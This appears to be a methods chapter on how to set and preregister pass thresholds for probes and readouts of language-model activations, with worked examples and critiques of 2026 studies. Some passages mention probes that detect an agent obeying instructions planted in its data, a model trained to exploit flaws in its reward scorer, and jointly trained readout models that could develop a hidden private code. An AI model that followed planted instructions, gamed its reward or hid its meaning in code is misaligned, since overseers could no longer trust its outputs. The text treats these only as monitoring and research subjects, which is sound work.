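A threshold of "60% of the label ceiling" asks for an R² of 0.48 if the ceiling is 0.80 but only 0.16 if it is 0.26. This is fair to readouts tested on noisy labels, but it doesn't take into account how much a simple rule would achieve. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a score that does:

share of headroom = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

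The floor is the R² that a stated set of simple inputs can reach, and the ceiling is the highest R² that any predictor could reach from the full input. Garg probed a network trained on single-cell gene activity for how much each gene's activity varies. The probe's R² was 0.81 on one dataset, where the floor was 0.60, and 0.57 on another, where the floor was 0.13. Despite the difference in R², the probe recovered similar shares of the gap between floor and ceiling, 57% and 52%.

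Another of Garg's experiments shows how a flat threshold can make a change in the data look like a failure of the network. Small networks learned to combine the results of several studies, a task for which the ceiling can be calculated exactly. On a new type of data, the R² of a probe for one quantity in that calculation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, but the share of headroom rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. No readout could have passed an R² threshold of 0.50 on the new data.

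The share becomes unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. With a floor of 0.78 and a ceiling of 0.80, a change of 0.01 in the probe's R² moves the share by 50 points. Underestimating the ceiling inflates the share. For published language-model probes, Garg avoided this by setting the ceiling to 1. Probes for the coordinates of places around the world still recovered 63–77% of the headroom above a floor of 0.61, set by the letter sequences in the places' names. For places in New York City, the R² values were 0.22 and 0.36, and the floor was 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37). Those two scores therefore don't show that the models contain location information beyond what is in the names.

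### The errors that a use can tolerate

If a readout will raise alarms, its users can say in advance how many false ones they can handle. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) converts false-alarm rates into daily counts for detectors in industrial plants. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% means about 29. If the operators have time to check three a day, they can set the limit at about 0.1% before anyone builds the detector.

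This approach needs a cut-off for raising the alarm and a pass threshold for the share of real cases the probe must catch at that cut-off. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) set false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% and required the probe to catch at least 80% of real cases under each.

To set the cut-off, the researcher needs safe cases that played no part in training the probe. Suppose there are m of them, all independent, and the cut-off is the highest of their scores. It breaks the 5% limit only if all m scores fell below the level that 5% of safe cases exceed, which has a probability of 0.95 to the power m. Keeping this probability to 5% requires

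m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

or 59 safe cases. A 10% limit requires 29. With more cases, the researcher can choose a lower cut-off, such as the second- or third-highest score, and catch more of the real ones.

Ten attempts at one task don't count as ten independent cases. If someone has to investigate whenever any attempt sets off an alarm, the false-alarm limit should apply to the whole task. With a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt and ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

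Gao tested probes on four benchmarks. The table gives the results for probes that used only activations.

| What the probe predicts | AUROC | Real cases caught at the 5% limit | Real cases caught at the 10% limit | Actual false alarms at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt is high-stakes | 0.945 | 50% | 65% | 2% |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.934 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
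| Whether an agent will carry out instructions planted in its data | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 19% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No cut-off | No cut-off | No cut-off |

No probe reached 80%, even though three of the four AUROCs look good. The web agent had only 23 independent safe cases, too few for the rule to set a cut-off. For the planted instructions, false alarms were nearly double the limit. Gao calculates that this would happen less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases resembled those used to set the cut-off, so a false-alarm limit holds only when the two sets of cases are similar.

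Of all the sources for a threshold, this one is most clearly connected to the consequences of a wrong readout. But it requires someone to know how much harm errors do, and Gao's benchmark tests did not measure the cost of human review or of blocked actions. Gao fixed the 80% figure beforehand but says it is not a universal optimum. A purely scientific claim may have no users to set a limit.

### Convention

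Researchers often use a customary threshold, such as an AUROC of 0.70. This makes studies easier to compare and gives readers less reason to suspect that someone chose the threshold to suit a particular probe. But a customary threshold may have no connection to the claim being tested. Garg re-examined probes that predicted the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of a chatbot's users with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. These probes would pass almost any customary threshold, but a classifier based on word sequences in the same conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98.

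Aamir and Bin Adil offer some evidence for their threshold of 0.70. In the model with the highest AUROC, 0.778, removing the direction lowered the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers for wrong ones by 4.8 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3). Removing a direction that had barely passed, at 0.710, had no detectable effect, and neither did removing one that had failed. They conclude that directions that pass by a wider margin have larger causal effects.

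Three models are a small sample. For the failed direction, the interval runs from a reduction of 5.9 points to an increase of 2.1, so it includes the strongest direction's 4.8-point reduction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that directions below the threshold have no effect. If anything, the result at 0.710 suggests that a threshold of 0.70 is too low for predicting causal effects.

None of the studies cited in this section gives a single pass threshold meant for all probes. Garg argues that a raw score has no fixed meaning, and if so, no such threshold can exist.

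### The smallest improvement worth claiming

Suppose a support service wants to predict people's distress, as rated by trained readers on a scale from 0 to 10, from a language model's activations. (All figures in this example are invented.) The researcher has a probe, and the strongest baseline on the development set is a text-only model. The confirmatory set has 400 messages, each from a different person, and the text-only model gets an R² of 0.31 on it.

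An improvement is worth claiming only if it is large enough to change what somebody does or believes. Here the researcher and the service agree on a minimum gain of 0.10 in R² before using the confirmatory set. If the ratings have a variance of 4, raising R² from 0.31 to 0.41 would lower the mean squared error from 2.76 to 2.36 and the typical error from 1.66 points to 1.54. The service might reasonably decide that anything less than this modest gain wouldn't justify running the probe.

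The researcher should also consider how much the baselines differ from one another. If several sensible text-only models scored between 0.24 and 0.31 on the development set, someone else could plausibly build one that scores 0.35. A claimed improvement of 0.04 over the best baseline might then disappear, while an improvement of 0.10 would probably survive.

The required improvement must also be possible. If the label ceiling is 0.80, it is 0.49 above the text-only model's score, and the required 0.10 is about a fifth of that gap. If the ceiling is 0.38, the gap is only 0.07, so even a perfect readout would be expected to fail, and the researcher would need better labels before testing any readout.

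The researcher fixes the 0.10, the text-only model and the method for calculating the difference in advance, but doesn't know the 0.31 until the confirmatory set is used. Adding 0.10 to the text-only model's score on the development set and using the sum as a flat threshold would be a mistake. If the confirmatory messages were harder to rate, the probe and the text-only model would both score lower, and a good probe could fail for that reason alone.

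### Pass, fail or inconclusive

The rule for the distress probe is that the 95% interval for the improvement must lie above 0.10. It has three possible outcomes.

| Probe's R² | Improvement over the text-only model | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | Pass |
| 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.22 | Inconclusive |
| 0.32 | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.09 | Fail |

A flat rule of "R² above 0.30" would pass all three probes, but it would also pass the text-only model, which has no access to the activations.

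To calculate the interval, the researcher draws 400 messages at random from the confirmatory set, allowing repeats, and computes the R² of both models on this sample. The difference is one possible value of the improvement. After a few thousand repetitions, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these values. Both models must be scored on the same samples because a message that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and this shared difficulty largely cancels in the difference. If some people had written several messages, the researcher would have to resample people rather than messages. Aamir and Bin Adil resample whole questions for the same reason.

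If the rule uses only the point estimate, a probe can too easily pass by luck. With the interval widths in the table, if the true improvement were 0.05, half of what the service needs, the estimate would still exceed 0.10 about 11% of the time. If the true improvement were exactly 0.10, the estimate would exceed 0.10 half the time. The interval rule would pass the probe less than 0.1% of the time in the first case and 2.5% in the second.

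Aamir and Bin Adil used a language model to grade answers and compared its verdicts with a human's on 200 conversations. They had required a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.70 and got 0.707, which passed because their threshold applied to the point estimate. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.62 to 0.79, which includes 0.70, so the result would be inconclusive under the interval rule.

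The choice of rule doesn't always matter. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often pairs of defensible analyses lead to different claims about how a model produces its behaviour. Its rule required the lower end of the interval to exceed 0.20. The estimate was 0.73, with an interval from 0.725 to 0.738, so applying the threshold to the point estimate would have led to the same verdict. The study also set three levels of strictness, which required the most common claim to account for 95%, 90% or 80% of analyses. The actual share was 41%, so the verdict was the same at all three levels.

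The third verdict is necessary because a study can be too small to answer its question. With 25 messages, the interval for the distress probe would extend about 0.32 on either side of the estimate. A probe with a true improvement of 0.21 would pass only about 10% of the time. If every result short of a pass counted as a failure, about 90% of studies this size would count as evidence against a good probe.

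With three possible verdicts, a fail means that the whole interval lies below 0.10, so the improvement is probably too small to be worth claiming, though it may still be greater than zero. "Inconclusive" means that the data are compatible with improvements on both sides of the threshold. The wording of the verdict should preserve this distinction. Chen wrote decision rules before testing whether a position clue distorted the ranking of explanations, and recorded the verdict as "ranking harm not shown", which leaves open the possibility of some harm.

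A study can also set a minimum amount of data for a firm verdict. Gao required at least 40 cases in which an agent carried out planted instructions. The test produced 38, and Gao labelled the result "support-insufficient" instead of running more cases. *Before the Choice* required 180 pairs and had 293, so by its own standard, a shortage of data doesn't explain its negative verdict.

### How many examples the rule needs

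The distress probe's intervals extend 0.08 on either side, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.041. An estimate therefore passes at 0.18 or above and fails below 0.02. If estimates are normally distributed around the true improvement, the researcher can calculate how often each verdict will occur.

| True improvement | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than 0.1% | 31% | 69% |
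| 0.05 | Less than 0.1% | 77% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 2.5% | 95% | 2.5% |
| 0.15 | 23% | 77% | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 69% | 31% | Less than 0.1% |
| 0.30 | 99.8% | 0.2% | Less than 0.1% |

With 400 messages, the researcher can usually identify a useless probe or a very good one, but the result will usually be inconclusive for a probe with a true improvement of 0.15. The researcher can find this out before collecting any confirmatory data by estimating the standard error from the development set.

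To choose the number of messages, the researcher first decides which true improvement, d, the study should be able to confirm. For an 80% chance of passing, d must lie above 0.10 by 1.96 standard errors (the reach of the interval) plus another 0.84 (because 80% of estimates fall no further than that below the true value). Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of messages, this gives

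n ≈ 400 × (2.80 × 0.0408 / (d − 0.10))².

A conclusive result requires about 130 messages if the true improvement is 0.30, 520 if it is 0.20, 2,100 if it is 0.15, and 13,000 if it is 0.12. If the true improvement is exactly 0.10, 95% of studies will be inconclusive, however many messages they use.

The formula shows that a stricter margin requires more labelled messages. If the rule required only that the interval lie above zero, about 130 messages would be enough to confirm a true improvement of 0.20, rather than 520. A researcher who can't get 520 labelled messages could lower the margin and make a weaker claim, or keep it and accept a greater risk of an inconclusive result. Either choice is reasonable if the researcher makes it before seeing the confirmatory data.

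The plan should also cover what happens after an inconclusive verdict. Adding messages until the interval clears 0.10 gives a poor probe repeated chances to pass. Collecting a new confirmatory set, with its size fixed beforehand, and analysing it separately avoids this within each test, though every further set still gives the probe another chance to pass.

### Testing the threshold on planted and absent concepts

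A threshold can be wrong for reasons that no calculation reveals, such as a mistake in the code or a ridge penalty so heavy that nothing can pass. To check for this, the researcher can try the rule on artificial concepts with a true improvement that they control:

1. Give each development message a random value y that has nothing to do with its text.
2. Write this value into the activation along a fixed direction w, so that h′ = h + a·y·w, where a sets the strength.
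3. Run the whole procedure on samples of 400 messages, including the text-only model, the interval and the verdict.
4. Repeat this several hundred times with new random values and count the verdicts.

The text-only model can't predict y, so the improvement comes entirely from the planted signal. The rule should pass nearly every time when a is large enough to give a true improvement of 0.30, and almost never when a is zero, because the concept is then absent. Intermediate strengths show where the rule begins to pass, and the pass counts should roughly match the table of expected verdicts. If they don't, the researcher can still change the procedure, because the confirmatory set hasn't been used yet.

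An absent concept of this kind is easy to reject, so the researcher should also try a harder one. For example, y could be the message's word count plus noise, with nothing written into the activations. Both the text-only model and the probe can predict this y, but the probe should have little or no advantage. The concept should therefore fail or be inconclusive under a rule based on the probe's improvement over the text-only model, but it may well pass a rule of "R² above 0.30".

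Aamir and Bin Adil ran a positive control on each of their eight models, using the same procedure to find a direction that separates conversations in which the user objects from those in which the user doesn't. The AUROC was 1.000 every time. They take this as evidence that models below the threshold lack a usable direction for giving in. The control rules out a broken procedure, but whether the user has objected is obvious from the prompt, so a procedure that detects this could still miss a faint signal. A planted signal with a true AUROC of 0.75 would have tested that more directly.

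As a negative control, they removed the direction that had failed the threshold, to check that removing an arbitrary direction didn't change the model's behaviour. The experiment's wide interval limits what this control can show too.

### McCann's four bars

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) fixed four numerical thresholds, called bars, for accepting a complete description of a small network. The network has two layers and 104,448 weights. It reads strings of brackets and outputs, at every position, the bracket type, the nesting depth and whether the string is still valid. The description assigns roles to parts of the network, such as counting depth.

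McCann applied the pass thresholds to this network, then tested whether its description carried over to four others. These shared its input and output weights, but the layers in between were trained from different random starting points, or seeds.

| Bar | What it measures | Threshold | Original network | Four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Distance between the network's answers and those of the described algorithm (KL divergence, which is 0 if they are identical) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174, a miss | Three pass, one misses |
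| Parametric | Largest mean squared difference between corresponding sets of weights | Below 0.001 | 0, a pass | 0.26 to 0.30, all fail |
| Causal | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of overriding one component | Above 0.99 | 0.9996, a pass | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |
| Predictive | Correlation between predicted and measured losses after removing one component | Above 0.99 | 0.9997, a pass | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |

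McCann explains that the three passes out of four were bound to happen. The parametric bar compares the network with its specification, which consisted of the network's own weights, slightly rearranged and annotated, so the difference between them is zero by construction.

McCann's results met the causal and predictive bars only after a change of method. The original plan was to predict each component's effect from the local slope of the network's loss. Over five seeds, these predictions correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59, far below 0.99. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, which add up the slope along the whole path from a component's average activation to its actual one. A mathematical identity guarantees that this sum equals the effect of replacing the actual activation with the average, which is what the experiment measures. A correlation of almost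 1 therefore shows only that the numerical approximation was accurate.

None of these three scores depends on the roles in the description. If McCann had swapped the labels of the depth counter and another component, the scores would have been the same. A negative control with deliberately wrong roles would have shown this beforehand. The thresholds did not change, so fixing a number in advance gives little protection if the calculation behind it can still change.

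The behavioural threshold was the only one the original network could have failed, and it did fail, with a value 1.74 times the limit. McCann reported the failure without loosening the threshold, but calls it a near miss and attributes most of it to the network's uncertainty between neighbouring depths. With ten million samples, the sampling error was well under 5% of the value, so under the three-verdict rule the result is a fail rather than inconclusive.

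There was also a decoy, made by blurring the weights that the network uses to report depth. On 100,000 samples, its behavioural score was 0.226, compared with 0.000232 for the real network. The score separates the two, but the threshold of 0.0001 rejects both. Any threshold from about 0.0003 to 0.2 would have accepted the real network and rejected the decoy. The decoy was too badly damaged to help choose a value within that range.

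The tests on other seeds were more informative because they could fail. The causal and predictive bars turned out to be the same calculation there, so the two columns of failures count as one. Most of the other networks behaved as the algorithm predicts, but the original network's components were a poor guide to how much the other networks' components mattered. The description could still be right for the original network, but it can't be assumed to apply to another network that does the same task.

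### When the readout is trained on the score

All these methods assume that a higher score means a better readout. If training rewards the score directly, it will keep any change that raises the score, even one unrelated to the claim.

Suppose the support service wants descriptions in English instead of numbers. One model describes each activation, a second predicts the distress rating from the description, and both are trained to bring the prediction closer to the actual rating. Like the two halves of a language autoencoder, they may develop a private code, such as mentioning the weather whenever distress is high. Testing on new messages wouldn't reveal the code, because it works on them too.

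The verdict should therefore depend on something that training didn't reward. For these descriptions, that could be the share of their sentences about the message that human readers judge to be true, with its own threshold. Rewording the descriptions, as in the tests of language autoencoders, is another useful check. If the researcher uses one of these checks to decide when to stop training, it becomes part of the training, and the verdict needs a different check.

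Training a readout on a score raises the score it can reach, even if the readout is spurious, so the null scores have to come from readouts trained the same way. For example, Korznikov and colleagues' partly random sparse autoencoders give a much higher threshold than completely untrained ones would.

Researchers can also adjust the network they are describing to improve its score. McCann had planned to train the bracket network with a penalty on the size of its weights, but found that this would keep the network's error at about 0.001, ten times the behavioural limit, and so switched to a different penalty. The change was a sensible way to get a more accurate network, and McCann discloses it in the paper. But the behavioural score now partly reflects how the network was trained to perform the task, which is little evidence that the description of its components is right.

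Training on the deciding score is less of a problem when that score measures what the user wants. Gao retrained the refusal probe to do well at low false-alarm rates instead of maximising AUROC. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share of refusals it caught at the 10% false-alarm limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, just above the required 80%. Someone who needs an alarm would prefer the retrained probe. Gao doesn't count this as a pass, because the test results were known before the retraining. A separate version for the 5% limit caught only 57.4% of refusals, down from 71.9%.

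## Registering the rule and keeping to it

Gao could have reported the retrained refusal probe as a pass, since it cleared a threshold fixed in advance. Only Gao's own account tells readers that the retraining came after the test results. Registration makes readers less dependent on such disclosures. The researcher records the whole rule before anyone sees the data that will decide the result, in a form whose date others can check, and later reports every departure from it.

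### How a fixed threshold can still be tuned

In a hypothetical example, the sentiment probe must classify at least 80 of 100 confirmatory reviews correctly to pass, and it gets 78. The researcher can still turn this result into a pass without changing the threshold.

One way is to drop examples. The researcher reads the 22 mistakes, decides that four of those reviews are sarcastic and have no clear label, and removes them. The probe's score rises from 78 out of 100 to 78 out of 96, or 81%. Excluding sarcasm is defensible, but the researcher looked for it only among the mistakes, so any sarcastic reviews that the probe got right still count.

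The researcher can also narrow the claim. If the probe got 45 of 52 short reviews right and 33 of 48 long ones, the researcher can report that it detects sentiment in short reviews with 87% accuracy. That may be true, but the researcher could also have divided the reviews by genre, year or website, and with enough divisions some group will nearly always be above 80%, so the narrower claim needs to be tested on new reviews.

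Changing the score has a similar effect, since a probe that fails on accuracy may do well on AUROC. So does collecting a second confirmatory set after a failure and reporting only that one. If a useless probe passes 5% of the time, it will pass at least one of three sets about 14% of the time.

Tuning can also happen before registration, in unreported pilots. Suppose a researcher tries 15 definitions of "positive" and registers the one that works best. If all the trials used the development set, the confirmatory score is still sound for that definition, but readers who don't know about the other 14 will think the result is more general than it is. If the trials used the confirmatory reviews, the researcher set the threshold already knowing how the readout scored on them.

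Vague wording can do similar damage without any bad intent. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) counts how many of 12 published claims about compressed models fall below a planning threshold. Its registration set a margin of two percentage points but added "(and at the claim's own margin when it states one)". The first pass found one claim below the threshold. The researchers then read the added words as allowing a different margin for each claim, which raised the count to five. Another decision lowered it to four, and the published version reported four for ten days. But none of the sources stated a margin, and the analysis had used the largest difference each source reported. A dated amendment restored the uniform margin, and the count went back to one.

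### What to write down

Here is a registration for the distress probe from the previous section, again with invented details.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Activations predict rated distress better than a text-only model does, for English messages to this service |
| Readout | Ridge regression on the average activation over a message's tokens, with the weights in a stored file |
| Layer | 20 of 32, in a named version of the language model |
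| Data | The first 400 eligible messages to arrive after registration, one per person, each rated by four trained readers |
| Score formula | The probe's R² minus the text-only model's R² on the same messages |
| Baselines | The text-only model, with its weights in a second stored file |
| Threshold | The 95% interval for the difference, from 5,000 resamples of people, lies above 0.10 |
| Exclusions | Messages under five words or not in English, removed before anyone runs the probe |
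| Verdicts | Pass, inconclusive or fail, with the sentence to publish in each case |
| Pilots already run | 1,920 probes compared on the development set, and an earlier confirmatory set of 150 messages with an inconclusive result |
| Invalid test | The label ceiling is below 0.50, or the stored probe no longer reproduces its scores on ten saved activations |

The data line gives the most protection, because nobody can tune a probe on messages that people haven't written yet. If the data already exist, a colleague can withhold the labels until the probe's predictions are final.

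Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template for experiments in which language models replace human participants. Most of it also suits readouts. The researcher registers the exact model version, including any numerical compression, and the full text of every prompt, along with the version and prompt of any language model that grades the outputs. The researcher also attests that data collection hasn't begun. Vaccaro allows staged designs if the researcher registers the rule for moving between stages. For example, a researcher might commit to using easier items if pilot accuracy is below 20%.

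Writing out the verdicts beforehand makes it harder to present a failure as a partial success. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) paired each possible outcome with a claim written in advance. All three of its first-stage tests failed, including one that required 25 of 50 test worlds to be measurable and found 11. *Explanation Multiplicity* had two abstracts drafted before its main analysis, one for each direction the result might take.

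When registering a rule, it is easy to leave out the conditions that make a test invalid. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small language models on invented words to see whether they would learn that objects with the same name share a shape. One registered criterion required accuracy in unfamiliar sentence patterns to be at least 75% of accuracy in familiar ones. Both accuracies were close to 50%, the level of guessing, so the ratio was near 1 and models that had learned nothing relevant met the criterion. Cacioli calls the hypothesis "vacuously confirmed". If the rule had counted the ratio only when familiar accuracy was clearly above chance, the test would have been invalid instead.

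Another of Cacioli's criteria required the models to differ from an ideal learner by at most 0.1 nats, but they differed by 0.19. Cacioli reports the miss but argues that the threshold was inappropriate, because the models and the ideal learner had chosen between different sets of answers. That may be right, but the mismatch existed before the models produced any results. Readers can't easily distinguish a late discovery from an excuse, so the verdict should remain a miss, with the explanation next to it.

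Simulating the rule before collecting data can reveal such mistakes. A follow-up experiment in *Before the Choice* used pairs of scenarios with two possible answers, where the correct answer switched between the two scenarios. The original threshold was based on a 25% chance of guessing both answers correctly. But a decoder that always gives the two scenarios different answers, but assigns them at random, gets both right half the time. Simulations exposed the error, and the study replaced the threshold before recording any activations. It then scored each scenario separately and got 52.1%, against a chance level of 50% (p = 0.18).

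A registration is useful only if readers can trust its date. Version-control software records who changed which file and when, but the dates come from the researcher's own computer and can be false. Vaccaro recommends a public registry such as OSF Registries. Researchers who want to keep the plan private can publish its hash, a short string computed from the file that will no longer match if anyone edits the text.

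### Changing the plan openly

Most plans need some changes, and it is useful to distinguish those made before seeing any results they could affect from those made after. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), which reports four registered studies of a specialised language model, allowed changes without a new registration only if they left the requests to the model, their order and the scoring untouched. The researchers disclose two substantive exceptions to their plan. In one, they waived a stopping rule and let a run continue after a failed check had stopped it. Their log gives the date and reason for each exception, and the outputs they had seen by then.

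Researchers sometimes discover only later that they departed from the registered plan. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) lists these departures separately from amendments. One was a check for leaked data that turned out to be narrower than the registered version. Calling this an amendment would have suggested that someone chose the change beforehand.

Even narrowing a claim can be legitimate if the plan provided for it. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) dropped a planned check by human annotators. Its registration included a fallback for that case, so the paper gave its measure a more modest name and withdrew every claim that depended on the check. It also dropped one of three models. No fallback covered that decision, so readers have to judge it for themselves. Analyses devised afterwards can still be worth reporting under an exploratory label, as Chen does with the position rule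 that outscored GPT-4 on OpenAI's data.

### Passed, failed and unscoreable

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) followed a small language model that learned a rule during training and then lost it. For example, after "Sue cried because", the next pronoun should be "she". A model trained on web text got 94% of such cases right early in training and almost none by the end. Li and Sreedhar froze their predictions under version control, added later changes as dated amendments, and reported a verdict on all 42 predictions.

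| Verdict | Number | Example of a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 22 | Reversing all the evidence for the rule in the training text destroys it |
| Failed | 12 | Adding evidence back restores it |
| Unscoreable | 8 | Reversing about two thirds of the evidence destroys it |

A prediction was unscoreable if it failed a validity check the researchers had set in advance. One check required a measure of the model's preference for "she" over "he" to reach a minimum value at some point in training. Another voided an experiment if the edited training text also damaged unrelated abilities. That check voided the experiment in the last row of the table, where the rule had disappeared in all three training runs, as predicted. Without the check, the prediction would have counted as a pass.

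The passes make up 65% of the scoreable predictions and 52% of all predictions. Neither figure measures how much to trust the theory, since some predictions were much riskier than others and several depended on the same training runs. Li and Sreedhar also registered seven results that would count heavily against their claims, and two of those results occurred.

Li and Sreedhar kept to the rule when it was inconvenient. They counted one prediction as a failure although it missed by only 0.008. They also recorded failures for two predictions that tested a theory about word frequency, even though the counter they used turned out to find no girls' names in the web text. Reclassifying those two as "unscoreable" would have been reasonable on the merits, but a researcher who can invent validity checks after a failure can remove any failure.

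Two of their precautions would suit probes. For one set of experiments, they wrote a second scoring program from the registered text alone and required it to agree with the first on artificial results before they looked at any real ones. A disagreement would have revealed ambiguous wording in the text. They also trained models from three more random starting points, which they have not yet evaluated. They plan to score these models only once, as a confirmatory test of two further predictions.

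### A grader tuned on 22 reports

When the score depends on judgement, the registration must also specify who or what will judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. An agent succeeded if its report established that the model had learned about these supposed flaws as a documented phenomenon. Only some of the agents could use a language autoencoder.

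Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the grader's instructions until its verdicts matched theirs, then froze the instructions and applied them to every run. Freezing the instructions holds all agents to the same standard and prevents anyone from loosening it after seeing which tools perform best.

The grader's match with the researchers on the 22 reports doesn't show that the standard is right. It is a development score, because the researchers tuned the instructions to produce it. Even if the frozen grader had agreed with them on all of 22 new reports, its true rate of disagreement could have been as high as 13% (the upper 95% limit).

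Freezing the grading instructions also preserves any bias already in them. The researchers thought the earlier grader they started from gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals rather than its training data, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. The clause is fair, since an agent can find the true cause from either source, but internal evidence is also what a language autoencoder supplies. Grading every report under both sets of instructions would show how much of the autoencoder's advantage depends on the clause.

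A stronger check is to compare the frozen grader's verdicts on the actual evaluation runs with the judgments of people who don't know those verdicts. In *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, three people scored all 396 runs without knowing the grader's verdicts. Compared with their scores, the grader had an F1 score of 0.82, a measure that falls when the grader accepts failures or misses successes.

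Agreement on one kind of output may not carry over to another. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a grader that recognised 97% of a data-analysis system's correct answers in one set of outputs but only 35% in the system's first responses, which were often too wordy for the grader to find the answer. If autoencoders make agents write longer reports, a grader with this weakness would give those agents lower scores because of the length.

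### When one registered analysis is not enough

A researcher can follow a registration perfectly and still get a result that another reasonable plan would have reversed. *Explanation Multiplicity* measures how often this happens in circuit finding, the search for the small set of connections inside a network that produces a behaviour. The study covers one model, GPT-2 small, and one task, in which the model must identify the recipient in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to".

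The registration listed 18,480 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. One of the seven circuit-finding objectives crashed, which left 15,840. Of those, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a claim such as "early layers, spread over many components".

The flip rate is the probability that two of these analyses, chosen at random, lead to different claims:

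F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where n_c is the number of analyses that lead to claim c and N is the total. If five of ten analyses point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers, 28 of the 90 ordered pairs agree and F is 0.69. The study's value was 0.73. The most common claim placed the behaviour in early layers and the runner-up placed it in late layers.

Each claim includes a size category, and the boundaries between categories are somewhat arbitrary. Nine other groupings gave flip rates between 0.70 and 0.77, so the choice of boundaries matters little. Circuit size itself matters a lot, since the flip rate fell to 0.27 among circuits of equal size, compared with 0.42 for random circuits. The discarded analyses also came mostly from certain settings. One scoring method lost 78% of its analyses and another lost 0.3%, so the flip rate of 0.73 describes a different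 mix of analyses from the one planned.

These figures concern circuits and can't be applied to probes. With only two verdicts, pass and fail, the flip rate can't even rise much above 0.5. But a probe's result also depends on choices that competent researchers could make differently, and a single registered analysis doesn't show how much those choices matter.

### Registering several analyses and a rule for combining them

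For the distress probe, the researcher might consider three layers, two ways of combining tokens, two ridge penalties and two text-only models equally defensible, which makes 24 analyses. Vaccaro suggests registering all 24, along with a rule for turning their results into one verdict.

| Rule | The probe passes if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | All 24 intervals lie above 0.10 | One badly chosen analysis can fail a good probe |
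| Share | At least 20 of the 24 intervals lie above 0.10 | Adding near-copies of one analysis changes the share |
| Average | The interval for the average improvement lies above 0.10 | Strong results can hide analyses in which the probe fails |

Suppose the true improvement is exactly 0.10 in every analysis, so that each passes 2.5% of the time. The worst-case rule then passes the probe at most 2.5% of the time. Under the share rule, the expected number of passes is 24 × 0.025, or 0.6, so the chance of 20 or more is at most 0.6/20, or 3%, however strongly the analyses are correlated. If a researcher instead reports any one analysis that passes, the chance of a false pass could be as high as 60%.

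All 24 results come from the same 400 messages, so the average rule needs an interval that accounts for the correlation between them. The researcher therefore has to run all 24 analyses on each resample of people before averaging the improvements.

The registration also has to include a rule for counting analyses that crash or give no result. If six of the 24 planned analyses crash and 14 of the other 18 pass, the pass rate is 78% of those that ran but 58% of those planned, so a threshold of "at least 75%" is met only if the crashed analyses are excluded.

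All the analyses in the set should test the same claim. If the claim is that layer 20 holds the information, a failure at layer 5 doesn't belong in the count.

### Objections to registration

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because anyone suspicious can run it again. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the problem, since it lets researchers try many versions and report one. In a simulation, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to drift towards a number mentioned earlier. Depending on the version, language models showed a strong effect, no effect or a strong reverse effect. The objection is also weaker for readouts that rely on human labels, because collecting 400 newly rated messages takes much longer than the few seconds needed to refit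 a probe.

Published code lets others repeat the reported analysis, as Vaccaro points out, but it isn't enough on its own because it doesn't show the versions that the researcher tried and abandoned.

Researchers can also game registration by exploring freely, finding a probe that passes, and then registering it as if the test were still to come. Vaccaro would require a history of pilots, so that leaving one out becomes a false statement that others might later expose. This requirement deters careless people more than dishonest ones. Testing on data that didn't exist at the time of registration, or against labels that someone else holds, is better protection.

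Registration does not require a p-value, though some researchers worry that it favours significance tests over estimation and prediction. The distress probe's rule uses an interval and a minimum gain, and Vaccaro notes that researchers can register error measures or prediction targets just as well.

A more serious concern is that registration discourages discovery. Many useful readouts began when somebody noticed an odd pattern that no plan could have included. Registration permits such work as long as the researcher labels it exploratory and tests the pattern on new data. Registration still takes time that could go into exploring, so it makes most sense for claims that other people will rely on.

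As evidence that registration works, Vaccaro cites findings from psychology and related fields that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so could differences between researchers who register and those who don't. Those who register may, for instance, test riskier ideas. The evidence also doesn't come from work on readouts.

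### Checking someone else's reported pass

1. Find the registration and check who can vouch for its date. If there isn't one, treat the result as exploratory.
2. Compare the registered claim with the one in the paper's title and abstract, word by word.
3. Check that the score formula, the baselines and the model version are the same in both.
4. Count the examples. The number registered minus the stated exclusions should equal the number scored.
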